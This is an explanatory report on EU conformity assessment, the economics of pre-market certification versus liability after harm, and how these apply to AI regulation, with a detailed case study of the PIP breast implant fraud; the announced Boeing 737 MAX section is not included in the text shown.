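# Conformity assessment and pre-market certification for AI systems, compared with review after the fact

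## How products are checked before and after sale

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. It can involve testing a kettle, auditing a factory or reviewing a design file. Many laws make this a condition of sale. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the condition to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants. Other regimes rely on post-hoc review, which means they let products onto the market first and act later through inspections, recalls, fines and lawsuits. The AI Act borrows most of its procedures from the rules for ordinary goods, where they are easier to follow.

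The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. The definition does not specify who must do this, so it covers a maker testing its own goods as well as an outside laboratory testing them. Pre-market certification is narrower because it requires written confirmation from a third party or an authority before sale or use.

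### From the New Approach to the New Legislative Framework

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community wrote technical details into its directives, product by product. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) calls this the "Old Approach". Ministers generally had to agree unanimously on the details, and technology changed while they negotiated. In 1985 they adopted the New Approach, under which legislators set only the essential requirements, the results a product must achieve, and leave the technical solutions to voluntary standards. A 1993 decision added a common set of assessment procedures to choose from.

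By 2003 ministers wanted clearer rules on assessment, the competence of assessors and checks after sale. The EU responded in 2008 with the New Legislative Framework, a package of two acts. Regulation 765/2008 covered accreditation (the vetting of assessors) and market surveillance. A separate regulation took over the surveillance rules in 2019, according to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The other act, *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2008), contains model clauses and does not bind manufacturers directly. The EU's legislators made a political commitment to use these clauses when they write product laws, but they may depart from them where a sector needs something else. Food, medicines and chemicals already had their own systems.

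The framework still covers a wide range of goods. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, lists machinery, gas appliances, medical equipment, toys and drones among them. It describes the Blue Guide as non-binding but key to interpreting the rules.

### From legal requirement to shop shelf

Under EU toy law, the parts of a wooden pull-along duck for one-year-olds must be too large for a small child to swallow or inhale. This is an essential requirement, and the law gives no measurements for it. Under Decision 768/2008, legislators should state such requirements as results to be achieved, but precisely enough that an assessor can apply them without a standard.

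The measurements come from a harmonised standard, which a European standardisation body writes at the Commission's request. The main series for toys is EN 71. A laboratory twists and pulls the duck's wheels and drops the toy. The duck fails if any piece comes off and fits inside a small test cylinder.

Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a duck that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission updates these references as standards change. It did so in April 2026 for bicycles, children's furniture and other consumer goods, according to UL Solutions' *EU adopts new implementing decision product safety standards* (2026).

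The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. For example, a test for loose wheels does not detect lead in the paint. Member states and the Commission can object to a standard that does not fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the standard's reference. Standards are voluntary, but a maker who does not follow one must show by other means that the product meets the essential requirements.

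Next the maker follows the assessment procedure in the toy law and compiles a technical file. The file contains a description of the duck, drawings, a risk analysis, the test reports and a list of the standards the maker applied. If the maker did not follow a standard, the file has to explain what the maker did instead. Under the simplest procedure, nobody outside the company has to read the file before sale. The maker keeps it for ten years and gives it to authorities on reasoned request.

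The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, which identifies the product and the laws it meets, and takes responsibility for compliance. Finally, the maker puts the CE marking on the product to declare that it complies with all the EU laws that provide for the mark. The marking is not an official seal of approval. If a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products, took part in controlling production, its number appears beside the letters. A duck whose design a notified body has examined can therefore carry the same CE marking, without a number, as a duck that only its maker has checked.

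An importer must make sure that the manufacturer has followed the correct procedure and drawn up the required file, and a distributor must check for the required mark and accompanying papers. An importer who sells a product under its own name is legally treated as the manufacturer and takes on all the manufacturer's obligations. Once a product is on sale, public authorities can still remove it from the market through market surveillance.

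### Modules A to H

Decision 768/2008 sorts the assessment procedures into eight modules, some with variants. Legislators choose among them for each type of product, considering its risks and avoiding procedures too burdensome for those risks.

| Module | What the check covers | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| A. Internal production control | Design and production | The maker |
| B. Type examination | Design | A notified body |
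| C. Conformity to type | Production, against the approved type | The maker |
| D. Production quality assurance | Quality system for production, final inspection and testing | A notified body approves and audits the maker's system |
| E. Product quality assurance | Quality system for final inspection and testing | A notified body approves and audits the maker's system |
| F. Product verification | Finished products, every one or a statistical sample | A notified body |
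| G. Unit verification | Design and production of an individual item | A notified body |
| H. Full quality assurance | Quality system from design to final testing | A notified body approves and audits the maker's system; in variant H1 it also examines the design |

Module B covers only design, so legislators pair it with one of the production modules (C, D, E or F). Modules A, G and H cover both phases. Modules A1 and A2, which are variants of A, add some testing to the manufacturer's own checks. This testing is supervised by either a notified body or an accredited laboratory within the company that is separate from design and production.

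For a type examination, the maker applies to one notified body of its choice, declares that it has not applied to another, and hands over the technical file and usually a specimen. The body checks that the specimen matches the file. It also tests whether the maker applied harmonised standards correctly or, where the maker did not use them, whether its own solution meets the essential requirements. The body then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. It must tell the other notified bodies about refusals, which makes it harder for makers to shop around for a lenient examiner. The maker must report later changes that may affect compliance and get additional approval for them.

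Under modules D, E and H, auditors assess the manufacturer's quality management system rather than the product itself. This system consists of the documented procedures by which the manufacturer makes and tests its products (and, under H, designs them). Auditors visit the premises, and at least one of them must know the product technology. They return for periodic audits and may also arrive unannounced and run tests. Repeated visits catch gradual changes in production that a single examination of a specimen would miss. However, this approach assumes that good procedures lead to good products, which may not hold if the manufacturer is careless or dishonest.

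Having the maker choose and pay the notified body creates an obvious conflict of interest, which the Decision addresses with rules on independence. Notified bodies may not design, make or sell the products they assess, or offer consultancy that compromises their judgement. The pay of their managers and assessors may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. These rules protect the independence of individual assessors better than that of the firm, because the firm still earns its fees from companies whose products it may have to reject.

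Under the EU's 2009 Toy Safety Directive, the route for checking a toy duck depends on harmonised standards. If these standards cover all the relevant safety requirements and the maker has applied them, the maker carries out the assessment itself under module A. A notified body must examine the type, under module B followed by module C, if no such standards exist, if the maker has not applied them in full, or if the Commission has published one of them with a restriction. The maker must also go to a notified body if it thinks the toy's nature, design or purpose calls for an outside check.

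If the firm gives the duck a novel mechanism that no published standard covers, it can no longer clear the toy on its own, however good its workshop. This is sensible enough, since a maker mostly just has to run the tests when experts have settled how to test for a hazard, but otherwise someone else should judge its solution. A missing standard therefore changes who has to do the checking, and the AI Act has a similar rule for certain biometric systems. A new toy regulation replaces the directive in 2030 and, as Ashton notes, requires a digital product passport, a kind of electronic identity card for each product.

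All of these procedures were designed around a product's first sale. A 2022 Commission evaluation, summarised by Ashton, found that this makes them poorly suited to goods that people repair or recycle, since compliance may need checking again. EU law partly addresses this. Cooley's *The new blue* (2022) explains that a product substantially modified after sale may count as new and need a fresh assessment, depending partly on whether the change alters its original performance, purpose or type. This question comes up far more often for software that its maker updates every month than for a simple product such as a wooden duck.

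### From self-certification to licence

The modules are part of a wider range of controls before sale, from light to strict. Under self-certification, the lightest, the maker checks its own product and declares that it complies, as in module A. Under third-party certification, an independent body assesses the product and can refuse to certify it. The law sometimes requires this certificate, but in other cases only customers or insurers do.

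Under type approval, a public authority assesses a representative design, and its approval covers every unit the maker builds to that design. Car makers in Europe need this approval for each new model. The testing may be much like a module B examination, but a state authority is responsible for the result, rather than a body that is often private. Under licensing, which is stricter still, an activity is unlawful until an authority permits a particular firm to carry it out, usually with conditions. The authority may have wide discretion. A medicines regulator, for example, weighs a drug's benefits against its harms, which requires more judgment than checking a toy against a list.

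This order is based on how much an outsider decides. It doesn't reliably show how thoroughly a product is checked, since an authority that approves a product on paperwork alone may learn less about it than a conscientious maker with a good laboratory.

### Certifying products, organisations and certifiers

A certificate can also cover an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. An auditor who certifies a company against it confirms that the company has policies, assigned responsibilities, and procedures for assessing risks and correcting faults. Certification does not establish that any particular AI system from the company is accurate or safe. Modules D and H are tied more closely to the product, because the notified body judges whether the quality system ensures compliance with a specific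 product law.

Certifiers, laboratories and inspection bodies also need to be checked. Accreditation is a formal statement that such a body is competent to do a given kind of assessment. Under Regulation 765/2008, each EU state appoints a single national accreditation body, which works on a not-for-profit basis and may not compete with the bodies it accredits or hold shares in them. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate it. The legislators ruled out competition between accreditation bodies because they regarded accreditation as the last level of control and feared that competition would commercialise it.

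An accredited laboratory becomes a notified body only when a state notifies it to the Commission and the other member states for a particular law and particular modules. They have two weeks to object if the laboratory is accredited and two months if it is not. An accreditation certificate is therefore only indirect evidence about the duck a child receives, because the certificate covers the laboratory, while the laboratory examines the design and the maker promises that each duck matches it.

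### Tools for acting after release

In market surveillance, public authorities check that products comply with the law and endanger nobody. Under the model clauses of Decision 768/2008, an authority that has reason to suspect a toy evaluates it against all the legal requirements. If the toy fails, the authority orders the responsible company to fix it, withdraw it from the supply chain, or recall it from people who already own it. If the company does not act, the authority can ban the toy from its national market and must alert the other member states. An authority can issue an order over missing paperwork alone, and it can also act against a toy that meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

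These powers are strong on paper, but authorities inspect few products. Figures collected by Ashton show that they checked 102 products per million EU inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. Customs checks fell from 203 per million imported items in 2022 to 82 in 2024, as small parcels from online shops surged. When authorities examined toys and small electronics on four large marketplaces in spring 2025, they found that 55% broke the rules, and laboratory testing found 84% dangerous. They had chosen those goods because they expected problems, so the rates do not represent toys in general. But the rates do suggest that many sellers skip the assessment or get it wrong with little fear of being caught.

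The EU's alert system for dangerous goods, Safety Gate, recorded 4,671 alerts in 2025, 13% more than in 2024, and toys made up 16% of them. The count alone does not show whether danger increased or detection improved. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports on a sweep of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products, in which more than four in ten lacked required information such as a responsible contact in the EU. These omissions break the rules but do not show that the goods were unsafe.

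Authorities can learn of faults from companies if the law requires companies to report them. A toy maker who learns that a product presents a risk must tell the authorities immediately and take corrective measures. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Such reporting is only as good as the maker's own monitoring, and it relies on companies to disclose bad news about themselves.

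Agencies can also investigate a company and seek fines or binding orders. Some enforce a product law, while others, like the US Federal Trade Commission, police unfair and deceptive business practices generally and can bring a case over a product that never needed approval. Injured people can also sue for compensation. Under EU product liability law, a maker or importer can owe damages if its non-compliant product causes injury, even if the product has a CE mark. Agency action and lawsuits give companies a reason to design products that avoid harm, provided that they expect someone to trace the harm to their product and make them pay for it.

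The Commission is trying to strengthen checks after sale. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law in September that would make online marketplaces liable, charge a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement.

Most regimes mix checks before and after release. Medicines need a licence, and doctors keep reporting side effects for as long as a drug is in use. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and a regulator can order a recall. In Europe, toy makers using module A do the check before sale themselves, so the first outsider to open the technical file may be an inspector who has already found the toy in a shop. Findings after sale can also affect the earlier checks. When surveillance authorities find that a product breaks the law, they inform the notified body concerned, which can suspend or withdraw a certificate.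 If the fault lies in the harmonised standard, the Commission takes the matter back to the body that wrote it.

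## The arguments for checking before release and for acting after harm

Since most regimes check products both before and after release, lawmakers mainly have to decide how much to rely on each. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the standard economic analysis of that choice, compares two ways of controlling accidents. Under liability, people who suffer harm can sue the injurer for damages. Under safety regulation, an authority sets precautions that a firm must take whether or not anyone gets hurt. Pre-market certification is a strict form of such regulation. Market surveillance falls between the two, since an inspector can act after a product goes on sale but before it hurts anyone.

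### Shavell's four factors

Knowledge about the risk is usually a reason to prefer liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. A firm tends to know its product, its customers and the price of a fix better than an official does. A regulator who cannot see these details has to set one rule for everyone. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that the best uniform rule suits a firm of average risk. It makes safer firms spend too much on precautions and lets more dangerous firms spend too little. But sometimes the regulator knows more. A health agency may understand the long-term effects of a chemical better than the factory that uses it, and a factory that underestimates the danger will take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the harm.

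The case for regulation over liability is stronger when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A firm worth $40m can lose no more than $40m, whether it causes $50m of harm or $5bn. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell's examples of nuclear accidents and asbestos suggest that large companies can be judgment-proof too.

Governments can require firms to buy insurance against harms they could not pay for themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the idea to the most capable AI models, explains that risk-based premiums make a firm pay for its expected losses in advance and spread them over time. The insurance has to be compulsory, because a firm has no interest in covering claims it could never pay. Raising liability without this requirement can backfire. When the United States effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for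 oil spills in 1990, Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut US oil shipments in vessels they owned or managed, which created an opening for shippers with fewer assets to lose.

The case for regulation is also stronger when those who cause harm may escape a lawsuit. Shavell gives the example of lung cancer, which might come from a patient's workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither. Harm can also take decades to appear, or be spread across so many people that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Harm from AI can be just as hard to trace. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects may see only a standard rejection letter. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) notes that victims can find it harder to get redress for algorithmic harms than for harms from traditional products. A public agency with the power to inspect the software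 can make redress easier to get, without any check before release.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after someone suffers harm, while reviewers must examine every product, including the harmless ones. For this reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* describes tort law, under which people sue for harm, as more effective for very unlikely events. But a very unlikely event, such as a nuclear accident, can also be a catastrophe that no firm could pay for, which favours regulation.

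### Why Shavell favours using both

In Shavell's 1983 model, a firm decides how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise its own expected cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more. The probability that victims sue after an accident is *q*, the harm is *h*, and the firm's assets are *y*. The formula takes the smaller of *h* and *y* because the firm cannot pay more than it has. The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The firm therefore takes too little care whenever victims might not sue or the harm exceeds its assets.

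Shavell illustrates this with firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The regulator knows the range but not how much harm each firm could cause. The best single standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone works better than this standard if firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, or if firms have $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time. The standard works better if firms have $60,000 and victims sue 50% of the time.

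When a regulator combines a standard with liability, it can set a lower standard, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. The lower standard spares the safer firms some needless expense. In the 90% case, the best standard falls to $70 and affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. In the 65% case, it falls to $76. In the 50% case, the threat of lawsuits is too weak to push any firm above $86.12, so liability adds nothing to the standard. Shavell concludes that joint use is generally best, unless lawsuits deter so little that they add nothing or so well that regulation is unnecessary. The model leaves out administrative costs, which could make liability alone the better choice in a close case.

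Combining checks before release with liability after harm works only if a firm that meets the standard can still be liable. Shavell describes this continued liability as the general legal principle. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes instead that AI developers receive protection from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing their models, if the developers accept private oversight. They would still face statutory claims and claims over their own use of the models. In Shavell's terms, this protection removes a reason to do more than the overseer requires, so the overseer would need stricter requirements to get the same level of care.

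### A worked example

Suppose a precaution costs $1m and cuts the chance of a $100m accident from 2% to 0.5%. The expected harm (the probability multiplied by the loss) falls from $2m to $0.5m. The precaution is worth taking because society spends $1m to avoid $1.5m of expected harm, a net gain of $0.5m.

The firm's figures are different. If it has $40m in assets and victims would sue half the time, its expected payout is 2% × 50% × $40m, or $0.4m, without the precaution and $0.1m with it. The firm would spend $1m to save $0.3m, so it skips the precaution. The table shows how the saving depends on the firm's assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

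| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Firm's saving from the $1m precaution |
|---|---|---|
| $100m or more | 100% | $1.5m |
| $100m or more | 50% | $0.75m |
| $40m | 100% | $0.6m |
| $40m | 50% | $0.3m |

The firm takes the precaution only if it can pay in full and victims are sure to sue. Suppose the government makes the $40m firm insure itself for $100m, and the insurer lowers the premium for firms that take the precaution. Taking it still saves the firm only $0.75m, because half the victims never sue. If the government instead makes the harm easy to trace but does not require insurance, the firm saves $0.6m. To get the firm to take the precaution, lawmakers would have to fix both problems or require the precaution directly.

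A mandatory review that enforces the precaution gains at most $0.5m per product. It gains less if some firms would have taken the precaution anyway, or if reviewers fail to notice that it is missing. Suppose 40% of firms would skip it and reviewers catch three-quarters of them. The average gain is then $0.15m per product reviewed, so a review that costs $0.2m costs more than it gains, even if it causes no delay.

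If the accident would instead cost $1bn, the precaution has a net benefit to society of $14m, but the firm with $40m still saves only $0.3m by taking it. Under the same assumptions about skipping and detection, review gains an average of $4.2m per product. This is a strong reason to reserve mandatory review for products that could cause very large losses. Requiring the precaution for a product that could cause only $20m of harm would cost $1m to save $0.3m.

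These calculations require known probabilities. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate how likely or severe the harm would be. A regulator then cannot compare the cost of review with its expected benefit, and has to consider other factors, such as whether the harm is reversible.

### The case for compliance by design

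Compliance by design means building legal requirements into a system during development to prevent breaches. The case for it rests on the premises that early choices largely determine later risk, that some harms are irreversible or go unnoticed, that lawmakers can state their requirements in advance, and that someone can check whether a system meets them.

Since 2018, Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has required organisations that decide why and how to use personal data to take "appropriate" technical and organisational measures to protect it, such as replacing names with codes. They must do this both when planning the work and while carrying it out. By default, they may also use only the data that each purpose requires. A social network, for example, may not make a user's profile public unless the user chooses this.

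Article 25 of the GDPR generally does not require anyone to approve a design before launch, so regulators mostly enforce it afterwards. In 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265m under the article, after outsiders had used Facebook's contact-search features to collect personal data on a large scale. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the data, while software makers are only encouraged to design products that meet it. A small business that buys its software may therefore be responsible for a design it cannot change.

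Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) goes further and proposes approval before release. Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, models the proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies could not sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms until they had shown a federal agency that the algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use, and that safeguards against harmful misuse were satisfactory. For other algorithms, the agency could set performance standards or require disclosure. In a 2016 essay, Tutt uses self-driving cars as an example of where trials before release are needed.

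Tutt argues that criminal law and lawsuits cannot cope with machine-learning systems, because even their makers struggle to predict or explain failures. When IBM's Watson competed on the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, and its engineers could only guess why. An agency reviewing systems before release may find such failures just as hard to predict, which could count against Tutt's proposal. But drug regulators often approve medicines based on trial results, even when nobody fully understands how the medicines work. An algorithm could undergo similar trials if the conditions resembled real use.

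### Early choices and the Collingridge dilemma

A firm that trains hiring software on its own past decisions may build old prejudices into it. The firm might remove them before launch by choosing different data, but if it waits, it has to retrain the system after customers have reorganised their recruitment around it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who accepts that it may be difficult to limit the harm from AI systems once they exist, but argues that this doesn't make it harder to direct their development beforehand.

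The British scholar David Collingridge raised a problem for this view in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know which changes it needs. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A rigorous review of car designs at that time might have reduced the dust but done nothing about smog.

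*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly argues that even sophisticated checks before release cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real-world use of AI systems, and that governments should pay more attention to responding after harm occurs.

The dilemma is weaker for hazards that people already understand. A reviewer can test whether hiring software rejects equally qualified applicants of one race more often without foreseeing every effect of the software. For unknown hazards, Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct. Design rules can help by requiring developers to keep logs, start with a limited release and be able to reverse updates. The form of release also affects how easily a model can be corrected. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, but if it publishes the model for download, it cannot recall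 the copies. Early checks are therefore more valuable for downloadable models, even though reviewers know no more about the unknown hazards of these models than about those of hosted ones.

### Harms that are irreversible or go unnoticed

Prevention matters most when compensation cannot repair the damage. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research institute LawAI, gives physical injury and interference in an election as examples. Prevention also matters when harm happens quickly, because a fake video that spreads in the last days of a campaign, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, may do its damage before any authority can respond. The paper also points out that the two approaches place costs on different people. Developers pay first for prevention and usually pass the cost on to consumers. When the law applies only after harm, victims bear the loss first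 and must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. The worked example above does not account for this difference, because it treats a dollar lost by an injured person the same as a dollar lost by a shareholder.

Some harms go unnoticed because nobody has looked for them, and liability can make this worse. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) largely defends negligence law, under which a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care, as the main basis for AI lawsuits. But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their most advanced systems. A developer that studies a danger may produce evidence that victims later use in court. This seriously weakens the argument that liability works because firms know their own products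 best. Ramakrishnan therefore wants public institutions or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks properly.

Many harms from AI can be seen and corrected. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan and the customer complains, the bank can reconsider. A check before release can also miss a hidden harm, for instance if hiring software treats groups equally in the test data but not among real applicants. Finding that disparity requires monitoring the software while it is in use.

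### Stating the requirements in advance

Many legal duties have no test as simple as the cylinder for loose toy parts. Article 25 requires organisations to consider the state of the art, the cost, the context and the risks when choosing appropriate measures, and two competent engineers could choose differently. Discrimination law is also hard to turn into code, because the criteria an employer may use can depend on the job. For example, a strength test may be justified for firefighters but not for accountants.

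Lawmakers can still make parts of an open-ended duty more precise. The GDPR's rule on default settings is easier to check than its general duty to take appropriate measures, because an inspector can open a new account and see who can view it. The agency Tutt proposes would develop standards with industry and require approval only for some classes of algorithm. But developers may concentrate on the parts of a duty that have a test and neglect the rest.

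There may also be no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. LawAI argues in a blog post that approval systems depend on regulators distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable risks, which is difficult when experts dispute the underlying assessments. Liability does not require this agreement in advance, because it lets a firm go ahead and holds it responsible for any harm it causes. This argument is strongest for strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of how careful it was. In a negligence case, a court must still decide what precautions were reasonable. Knowing what went wrong helps the court decide, but it can also make an accident look more predictable than it was.

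### Checking compliance without box-ticking

Even clear requirements do little good if firms learn to pass the check without making their products safer. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that an FDA-style regulator for AI could lead to "check-box certification", distract from existing enforcement powers and give industry a chance to capture the regulator.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to show why box-ticking can be profitable. In the model, a vendor chooses how open its AI system is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. A customer then decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it. The regulator can punish harm only if someone produces evidence. The vendor makes its system just open enough to meet the minimum requirement, because more openness costs money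 and makes penalties more likely. Customers who cannot easily switch to another vendor also monitor less, since they can do little with what they find. With less evidence available, the vendor spends less on safety while still meeting the requirement on paper.

In Burnat and Davidson's numerical illustration, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to show how the mechanism works, not to measure any real market. The model suggests that certification needs support from outside auditors whose access the vendor does not control, and from users who can report incidents directly to regulators. Liability tied to actual harm gives the vendor a further reason to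 reduce risk even when auditors find little, if victims can trace the harm and the vendor can pay.

### Advantages for incumbents and delays to useful products

A $200,000 review is a minor expense for a large company but takes a tenth of a start-up's $2m budget. Large companies can also spread the cost over more customers and afford lawyers who know the procedure. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier research suggesting that the cost of complying with AI rules can strengthen the companies that already dominate a market. These companies may welcome a strict review if it keeps competitors out.

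Exempting small firms from review before release conflicts with Shavell's analysis. Small firms are often the least able to pay for the harm they cause, so an exemption removes the check on the firms that lawsuits deter least. Governments can instead subsidise the review or base the requirement on what a product could do, regardless of the firm's size.

Liability can also favour large companies. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* cites an argument that it can create major barriers to market entry. It may not increase spending on safety, either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other firms. It finds that making the supplier liable for accidents encourages spending on safety by making accidents more expensive, but also lowers profits, which leaves everyone with less money to spend on safety. Which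 effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs. The supplier may also pass its liability on to its customers by charging higher fees.

Delay is harder to remedy, because every safe product must wait along with the dangerous ones. Suppose each product in the worked example would bring its users $0.5m of benefit a month. If the possible accident costs $100m, a delay of one month cancels out even the maximum gain from review. If it costs $1bn, the average gain after paying for a $0.2m review is $4m, enough to justify a delay of up to eight months. An agency may find it hard to weigh delay against accidents, because the public can see the victims of a product it wrongly approved, while people whom a delayed product would have helped often never learn of it.

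Lawsuits can also deprive people of useful products. In the United States, manufacturers have withdrawn vaccines because of the risk of liability. Regulators can shorten the wait for approval by setting themselves deadlines, or by giving provisional approval on condition that the developer limits the first release and reports problems. Provisional approval still depends on someone examining the reports and withdrawing the product if the problems are serious.

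## Two failures of certification: PIP breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Certification before sale protects people only if the product they receive matches the one assessors approved. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with a silicone gel that was not in its approved design, and Boeing gave the flight-control software of its 737 MAX airliner much more power over the aircraft than the early safety assessment described.

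### How PIP kept its certificate

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991, and the company chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality management system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest-risk class of medical device in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the design file, and it certified the design in March 2004. In the file, PIP named a medical gel from the supplier Nusil.

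By then PIP had been using another gel for more than a year. Criminal investigators dated the switch to October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. At Mas's trial the prosecutor said PIP's own gel cost a seventh as much as the approved one, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. "I knew that the gel wasn't approved," Mas told police, according to AFP (2012), but he insisted that it was better. PIP used industrial-grade gel in 75% of its implants, according to AFP's *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (2013).

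TÜV made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV never inspected business records or had the implants examined in those years. The law allowed both, as well as unannounced visits, but did not routinely require them. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that the company's job was to certify the quality system and that PIP gave its auditors complete paperwork for the declared gel. Before audits, PIP's staff hid the documents and containers that would have revealed the fraud.

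PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the computer records but left a clue by not falsifying its purchases from Nusil. Those fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 silicone implants. TÜV's auditors told French investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and the French courts found that the auditors had reviewed the purchasing department from November 2004 onwards. TÜV replied that comparing purchases with output would have been complicated, because PIP bought many materials, held stocks and made other kinds of implant, and that an auditor would do it only if something seemed suspicious. That argument is reasonable for a modest shortfall but much weaker for a year with no purchases from Nusil.

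The French state inspected PIP even less often. Its health products agency, then called AFSSAPS, inspected the company in June 2001, found a significant number of discrepancies, accepted the company's answers and did not return until 2010. ANSM's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020), a summary of the official review, adds that TÜV did not forward its annual audit reports to the agency, which was relying on TÜV's certification.

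### How the fraud surfaced

The first warnings came from surgeons who had to remove burst implants. Health professionals reported 6 ruptures to the agency in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 29 in 2009. One surgeon wrote repeatedly and got no reply. The agency did not analyse the 2008 figures until mid-2009, when it had PIP's sales figures to compare them with. It summoned PIP at the end of 2009, after a tip-off, and found some of the company's answers inconsistent.

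Inspectors arrived in March 2010 and found six discarded containers of Silopren, an industrial silicone, lined up along an outside wall, according to Dawn. One inspector later said he had come across the drums by chance on the second day. The agency suspended the implants on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day. Over the following 21 months the agency received 11 times as many incident reports as in the previous nine years, many about ruptures from 2008 and 2009. Doctors had evidently reported to the surveillance system only a fraction of the failures they had seen.

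About 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, according to the European Commission's *Public consultation on the preliminary opinion* (2013). A 2012 European Commission press release gives the same figure for the number of implants sold. That would mean considerably fewer women, since most receive two. The press release lists around 40,000 women with the implants in the United Kingdom and 30,000 in France.

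PIP implants caused medical harm, but less than many women feared. *Safety of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) Silicone Breast Implants (2013 update)* (2014), an opinion by the EU scientific committee SCENIHR, found that they ruptured far more often than other makers' implants but found no link between ruptures and breast cancer. It also found no reliable evidence that a ruptured PIP implant was more dangerous than any other ruptured implant, and no convincing case for routinely removing intact ones. France had already advised removal as a precaution, and many women had surgery because nobody could tell from outside which gel their implants contained.

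### Whether the certifier had to pay

PIP was bankrupt, so the women looked for someone else to sue. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes claims against PIP's insurer, surgeons, clinics, the French health agency and TÜV. Euronews (2021) reported that TÜV's lawyer suggested the women were pursuing TÜV because it was solvent. That was probably part of the reason, as Shavell's account of judgment-proof firms would predict.

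Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court what the law required of a notified body. In Schmitt (2017), the EU Court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. However, they had to be alert, and if they had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether its certificate could remain in place.

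The ruling also established that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law. German courts rejected the claims, including Schmitt's in June 2017, as DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reported. TÜV counts more than 240 such decisions in Germany, and further dismissals in Belgium, Italy and Spain.

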